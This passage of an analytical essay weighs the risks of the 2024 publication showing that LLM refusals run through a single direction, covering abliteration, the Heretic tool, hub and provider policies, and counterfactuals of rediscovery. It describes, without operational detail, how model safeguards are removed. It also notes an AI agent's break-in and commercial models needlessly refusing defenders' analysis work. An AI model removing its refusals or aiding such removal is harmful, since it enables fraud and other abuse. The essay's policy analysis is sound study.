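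The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers non-binding advice. According to NPR's summary, the report notes that hubs can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, and recommends that developers assess a model's potential for harm before release. It acknowledges that once the weights are public, "distinguishing legitimate from malicious uses can be difficult". Hubs would have much the same problem judging harmful purposes as they have applying Hugging Face's word "designed", since most people who remove refusals don't declare a purpose.

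### Adam Hadley's proposals and the objections

Hadley's proposals of July 2026 go further than any of these measures:

1. Countries should agree within months on tests of terrorist misuse. Specialists in terrorism would design and publish them, and would measure a model's willingness to help separately from the quality of its help.
2. Anyone about to release the weights of a leading model should first try to remove its refusals, then publish the result. If they succeed and the model is highly capable, they might release it under controls or not at all.
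3. Model hubs, infrastructure companies and inference providers, which run models on behalf of customers, should share responsibility. Inference providers in particular should check on customers who run modified models at scale.

Hadley counts open weights among the most valuable developments in the field and says none of this is a case against them. He wants developers to build refusal so deeply into a model that nobody could remove it without ruining the rest of the model.

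No one yet knows how to make an open-weight model's refusals resist removal, so a resistance test would produce nearly the same result for every model. The decision would then depend on the model's capability, and the proposal would in effect limit how capable an open-weight model can be. Publishing the results would still have some value, because a developer could no longer present a high refusal rate as protection for weights that anyone can alter. But a government would learn more from OpenAI's method, which measures what the model can do without refusals.

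Security researchers have a good reason to oppose strict limits. In July 2026 Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an autonomous AI agent, and commercial models refused to help analyse the records of the attack. The company used the open-weights model GLM-5.2 instead (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). This is a strong example of the value of open weights and the harm of needless refusals. It is weaker evidence for the value of modified models, because GLM-5.2 appears to have done the job with its refusals in place. Giving verified defenders access to less restricted models would meet some of the need, although a small firm in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

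A limit on capable open-weight models would also leave the best AI with the few companies that can afford to build and host it. Weidmann objected to this on political grounds. Huang's letter makes the economic case that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an open model without training their own. Wright argues that the alarm over open weights is at least as much about competition between American companies as about safety. The companies on both sides have money at stake, which is a reason to check their evidence carefully but doesn't show whether a particular model is safe to release.

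Huang also claimed that open models are easier to make safe because more people can examine them and find flaws. Finding flaws makes ordinary software safer because users install the fixes, but someone who wants a model without refusals has no reason to install a better safeguard and can keep the old copy.

Requiring hubs to remove modified models would not affect the copies people already have, which is a reason not to rely on hubs. Weidmann also told NPR that he was working to keep Heretic available if hubs began to ban such models. Because no later measure can undo a release, there is a stronger case for checking models beforehand.

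Inference providers are a more promising place to intervene for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people who want a modified version will need someone else to run it. Customer checks would not affect the small models people run on laptops, but those are the least capable. The checks would also conflict with some providers' promise to keep no data, which attracts customers.

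Providers could move abroad, and Hadley expects that a company in a permissive country might offer a leading model without refusals to anyone with an account. Uploaders can move too, and Lin and colleagues had already traced many uncensored models to hubs other than Hugging Face. But the service that drew the most criticism in 2026 operated from Palo Alto, and no federal rule required it to build in any particular safeguard.

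## Would the modified models have existed anyway?

The platform rules and proposals of 2026 deal with modified models that already exist. How many of them exist because of the 2024 publication depends on what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that, but two of the people responsible have since given their views, and later events rule out some possible answers.

### What Nanda and Arditi said later

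Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, recalled in a later comment under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that the group had discussed whether to publish and that he had thought it "clearly fine". People already knew that cheap fine-tuning could stop a model refusing, so "anyone who actually cared would just do that". He reasoned that one such person is enough with open-weight models, because everyone else can download the result.

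"I was wrong on that one", he wrote, because there turned out to be real demand. By then, about 5,000 models on Hugging Face had "abliterated" in their names, and three of them had more than 100,000 downloads each. He guessed that people preferred the method because it was easier than fine-tuning and took less computing power, which matters a lot to hobbyists with limited hardware, and because others had written good software libraries and tutorials for it.

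He still believes the rest of the argument, that modified models "would have been available either way" and that the paper made no big difference to that.

The two positions are compatible because he made a prediction about makers and a separate claim about users. He expected people who remove refusals to have little use for another method, but thousands of uploads show otherwise. His claim that users need only one maker per model has held up better. Models from twenty accounts made up most of the downloads Sokhansanj recorded in 2025, so a small number of volunteers could have supplied most users.

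Nanda had also hoped that the paper would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards in open-weight models are. He thinks it probably did, but doesn't know whether anything changed as a result. He thinks the paper's influence on research outweighs all its other effects. It had more than 400 citations, it inspired at least some work at every leading AI company, and for a while it was a common answer when he asked people what had drawn them to interpretability. Nanda supervised the project, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, though his admission about demand weakens his own case.

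This influence surprised him because he had thought it was already widely accepted that models represent most concepts as single directions. He now thinks much of the appeal was the practical use, removing refusals. If so, the same demonstration produced both the scientific benefit and the hazard. The group had also made models refuse harmless requests, but it called that result unsurprising, and that result alone probably wouldn't have drawn many people into the field.

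In November 2026, Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn", which sounds much less confident than the 2024 ethics statement. The remark comes in a passage about whether platforms should host abliterated models, which is a different question from whether to publish the method.

### Two ways to judge a disclosure

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether a publication does more to help people who would misuse a technology or people who would prevent the misuse. How much it helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether publication leads people to look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to put into use.

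Skilled attackers gained very little from the April 2024 release, since they could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. Less skilled attackers stood to gain more, but most couldn't use the method until other people wrote software for it. Defenders started working on the problem, but they still have no reliable way to protect refusals, and any future solution won't protect models that people have already downloaded.

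Computer security researchers traditionally publish flaws so that vendors will repair them. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers shouldn't assume the same practice will favour defence in their field. By their test, the 2024 publication probably helped attackers more than defenders, though the help was small at first.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step assessment of the marginal risk of releasing open-weight models, compared with closed models and existing technology such as web search. The assessment also works for a published method if fine-tuning replaces web search in the comparison.

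| Step | Applied to the 2024 publication |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | The forum post named no particular misuse. Later concerns include hacking, fraud, sexual exploitation and terrorism. |
| Assess the risk that already existed | Anyone could download finished modified models, and a skilled person could make one for under $200. |
| Assess the defences that already existed | Refusal training was the main safeguard in a downloaded model. Laws against fraud and hacking applied as before. |
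| Look for evidence of added risk | People made more modified models, and made them faster. No public case shows an offence that needed an abliterated one. |
| Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk | Nobody can recall a model, and fine-tuning defeats most defences. |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | The answer depends on whether one volunteer per model was enough and on how soon someone else would have published. |

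The 2024 ethics statement dealt mostly with the risk that already existed. It didn't specify the threats it was considering, which matters because the added risk differs from one threat to another. The modified models of 2023 could already write a passable phishing email, so a fraudster gained almost nothing from a new way of making them. Explosives are more worrying because ordinary models refuse most requests about them, and a modified version of a strong new model might give better help than an old Dolphin model could.

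Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for many kinds of misuse. The same is true here, since there is fairly good evidence about the number of models but poor evidence about harm.

### Fewer models, later and at a higher price

Comparing the situation in 2026 with a world that has no modified models would overstate the publication's effect. Everything in the later counts would be attributed to the paper, including the Dolphin models, which Hartford had started nine months before the forum post, and the models that people made afterwards by fine-tuning.

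In a more realistic alternative, people would have kept removing refusals by fine-tuning alone. Popular models would have lost their refusals almost as quickly, given how fast Hartford had removed Mixtral's. Fine-tuning was also already cheap enough that the price would hardly have stopped a determined person.

Without the released methods, the models left unmodified would mainly have been the less popular ones. A volunteer who has to prepare training data and monitor a training run will pick a few models that many people want. In the 10a Labs census, people who fine-tuned on data without refusals published an average of 2.1 modified models each, compared with 3.5 for users of the older abliteration software and 4.6 for Heretic users. Part of the gap must come from the most enthusiastic makers choosing the most convenient method, but the averages rise as the methods get easier, as one would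 expect if effort was limiting how many models people modified.

The number of models the publication added before Heretic is harder to estimate, because the census average combines the months before and after the forum post. Lin and colleagues found 548 abliterated models about fourteen months after the post, or roughly 40 a month, and some of these would have existed in a fine-tuned version anyway. The method therefore probably added a few hundred models in this early period, most of them modified versions of models that already had an unrefusing alternative.

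### How soon others would have found it

Alternatively, a different group might have published the same method a few months later. By the end of 2023 several researchers had come close. According to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Zou and colleagues had found directions for harmfulness in the model Vicuna 13B, and strengthening one of them raised refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points. Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky, and her colleagues had used multiple-choice questions to find a refusal direction. Weakening it changed which answer a model picked, but didn't reliably stop refusals when the model wrote freely. Belrose and colleagues had shown how to erase a concept throughout a model, and tested this on grammar and gender.

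By 2023, one group of researchers could find something like a refusal direction, and another could erase a concept. The remaining step was to combine the two methods and check that the model still worked.

Arditi's group added this account of earlier research on 28 April, the day after publishing, because of a dispute in the comments. Zou wrote that his 2023 paper "shows exactly this". He also pointed to a demonstration in the paper's code repository that made a model answer a harmful request, and argued that removing refusals was merely the reverse of adding them.

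The group replied that the 2023 paper reported only how to add refusals. They hadn't known about the demonstration, which covered one request on one model. When they had tried simply reversing the effect, they couldn't consistently stop refusals without making the model incoherent. The exchange became heated and included an accusation of citation misconduct. Nanda agreed that the earlier work was highly relevant, and the group apologised for not citing it.

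Another researcher had also tried to bypass refusals this way, but had damaged the model too much for it to be useful. This researcher thought the 2024 result was new because it left the model's other abilities largely intact, worked on many models, and came with a way to make the change permanent. The researcher had found it easy to reduce refusals but hard to remove them completely without exactly the right technique. Zou disputed most of these points, saying that his own models had stayed coherent and that his team had tried something similar without finding much benefit.

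The dispute over credit affects the argument about risk. If Zou was right, the hazardous knowledge had already been public for six months, and the new post mainly drew attention to it. If Arditi's group was right, it had solved a problem that other capable people had failed to solve, and publishing the solution revealed more than the comparison with fine-tuning suggests.

The group has the stronger claim to novelty, because one successful demonstration is much weaker evidence than consistent results on 13 models. But the remaining step was small, and other researchers were working toward it. Zheng and colleagues were studying how models represent harmful requests in early 2024, and by that September Lee and colleagues had found a refusal pattern using their own method. Someone would probably have published a working method within a year, and quite possibly within six months.

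Panickssery's work shouldn't count as fully independent evidence that the modified models would have existed anyway. Arditi and Obeso began studying refusal under Panickssery's guidance in an earlier research programme, and Panickssery later co-authored the full paper with Arditi and colleagues. If that group had decided not to publish, Panickssery might have done the same. Zou's team had already put its demonstration online, so it had no obvious reason to hold back.

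Defending publication on the grounds of likely rediscovery has two problems. First, every group in a crowded field can make the same argument, so if all of them accept it, none will ever withhold a result. Second, the argument discounts the benefits of publication as much as the harm. If others would have found the refusal direction by the end of 2024, publication also brought the defensive research and the new interest in interpretability forward by only a few months. Nanda can't use rediscovery to excuse the modified models and also give the paper full credit for its influence on the field.

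### The idea, the code and the tool

The method became public through several releases by different people. Arditi's group released the idea and some demonstration code on the same day. According to the LessWrong post *what does abliteration actually cost*, one hobbyist then packaged the finding as a software library and another wrote a guide to using it. Weidmann released Heretic in late 2025.

The demonstration code was the easiest part to withhold, as Lermen and colleagues had withheld their methods the year before. Withholding it might not have delayed the modified models much, because the idea fits into a few paragraphs and a competent programmer could have turned it into code in a few days.

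The code also left users with a lot of work. One reader reproduced the result on several models but had a lot of trouble with Llama 3, the model people most wanted. Another found that the supporting software didn't appear to work with Llama 3 yet. Problems like these stop most hobbyists, and the library and the guide helped more people get past them. Nanda partly credits both for the method's popularity.

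Production surged eighteen months after the forum post. People used Heretic to publish 132 original models in its first month, while Lin and colleagues' count implies roughly 40 abliterated models a month in the earlier period. The comparison is rough because the two studies classified models differently, but the gap is large. People seem to have lacked usable software more than knowledge of the method.

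This makes the date of the original publication less important than it first appears. Somebody could have written a program like Heretic in the summer of 2024, but nobody released one that caught on. If Arditi's group had published six months later, Heretic might still have appeared at about the same time. It might also have been delayed, because by 2025 its developer could draw on more than a year of other people's experience with the method. Heretic depended on the idea being published, but the publication doesn't explain when the tool arrived or how well it worked.

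Noam Schwartz told NPR that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now run such a tool. That can only be true of small models, but these users are still a very different group from the people who could have followed the 2024 paper.

Weidmann could have defended releasing Heretic with the argument the researchers had used, that it made nothing newly possible. Hundreds of people had already published modified models, yet output rose sharply once Heretic appeared. The same argument would have been true of every release since Hartford's instructions in May 2023, but it can't be used to predict how many more people will remove refusals once doing so becomes easier.

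The researchers had less control than Weidmann over how their method was automated. They could have guessed that someone would automate it, as programmers often do with useful research, but they couldn't choose when or in what form. Weidmann built his tool specifically for people who couldn't do the work themselves.

### How much convenience matters

The strongest argument that convenience matters is that it can leave companies less time to defend themselves. When a developer releases a model that is good at finding software flaws, companies need to use it, or something like it, to fix their systems before attackers exploit those flaws. A few weeks between the release and the first modified copy would help them, but Heretic may remove that delay, as it did with Gemma 4. Hartford was also fast, but he chose which models to modify, and nobody could count on him to choose a particular one.

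Convenient tools also let people act alone. Someone planning a crime can remove a model's refusals at home without asking a volunteer to do it or uploading anything that a researcher could later count. The forum user who recommended Heretic for scam calls was advising someone who would probably never have prepared a training run. That person could have downloaded a model that had already been modified, but only if a suitable one existed.

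The argument that the release changed little is based on which models people use. The Dolphin family, used in 30 percent of the applications that 10a Labs found, began with fine-tuning and didn't need the refusal direction. Its creator has published 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face, including compressed copies. Another leading maker has fine-tuned models on filtered data since January 2024, three months before the forum post. Such makers gave programmers a steady supply of modified models, and the number of applications began growing months before Heretic was released.

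Fine-tuning could also have become a one-step process. By the summer of 2024 it took minutes, and suitable training data had been public for a year. If nobody had published abliteration, an enthusiast with Weidmann's views might well have automated fine-tuning instead. For some models, the absence of abliteration would hardly have mattered, since simple tricks in the wording of a request got past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time.

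This argument is convincing for the typical user. Someone who wanted a chatbot for fiction or a hobby project would have found one without the 2024 paper. But typical users were never the main concern about modified models, and a count of applications can't show whether the ease of removing refusals helped even one dangerous person get a more capable model, or get it sooner.
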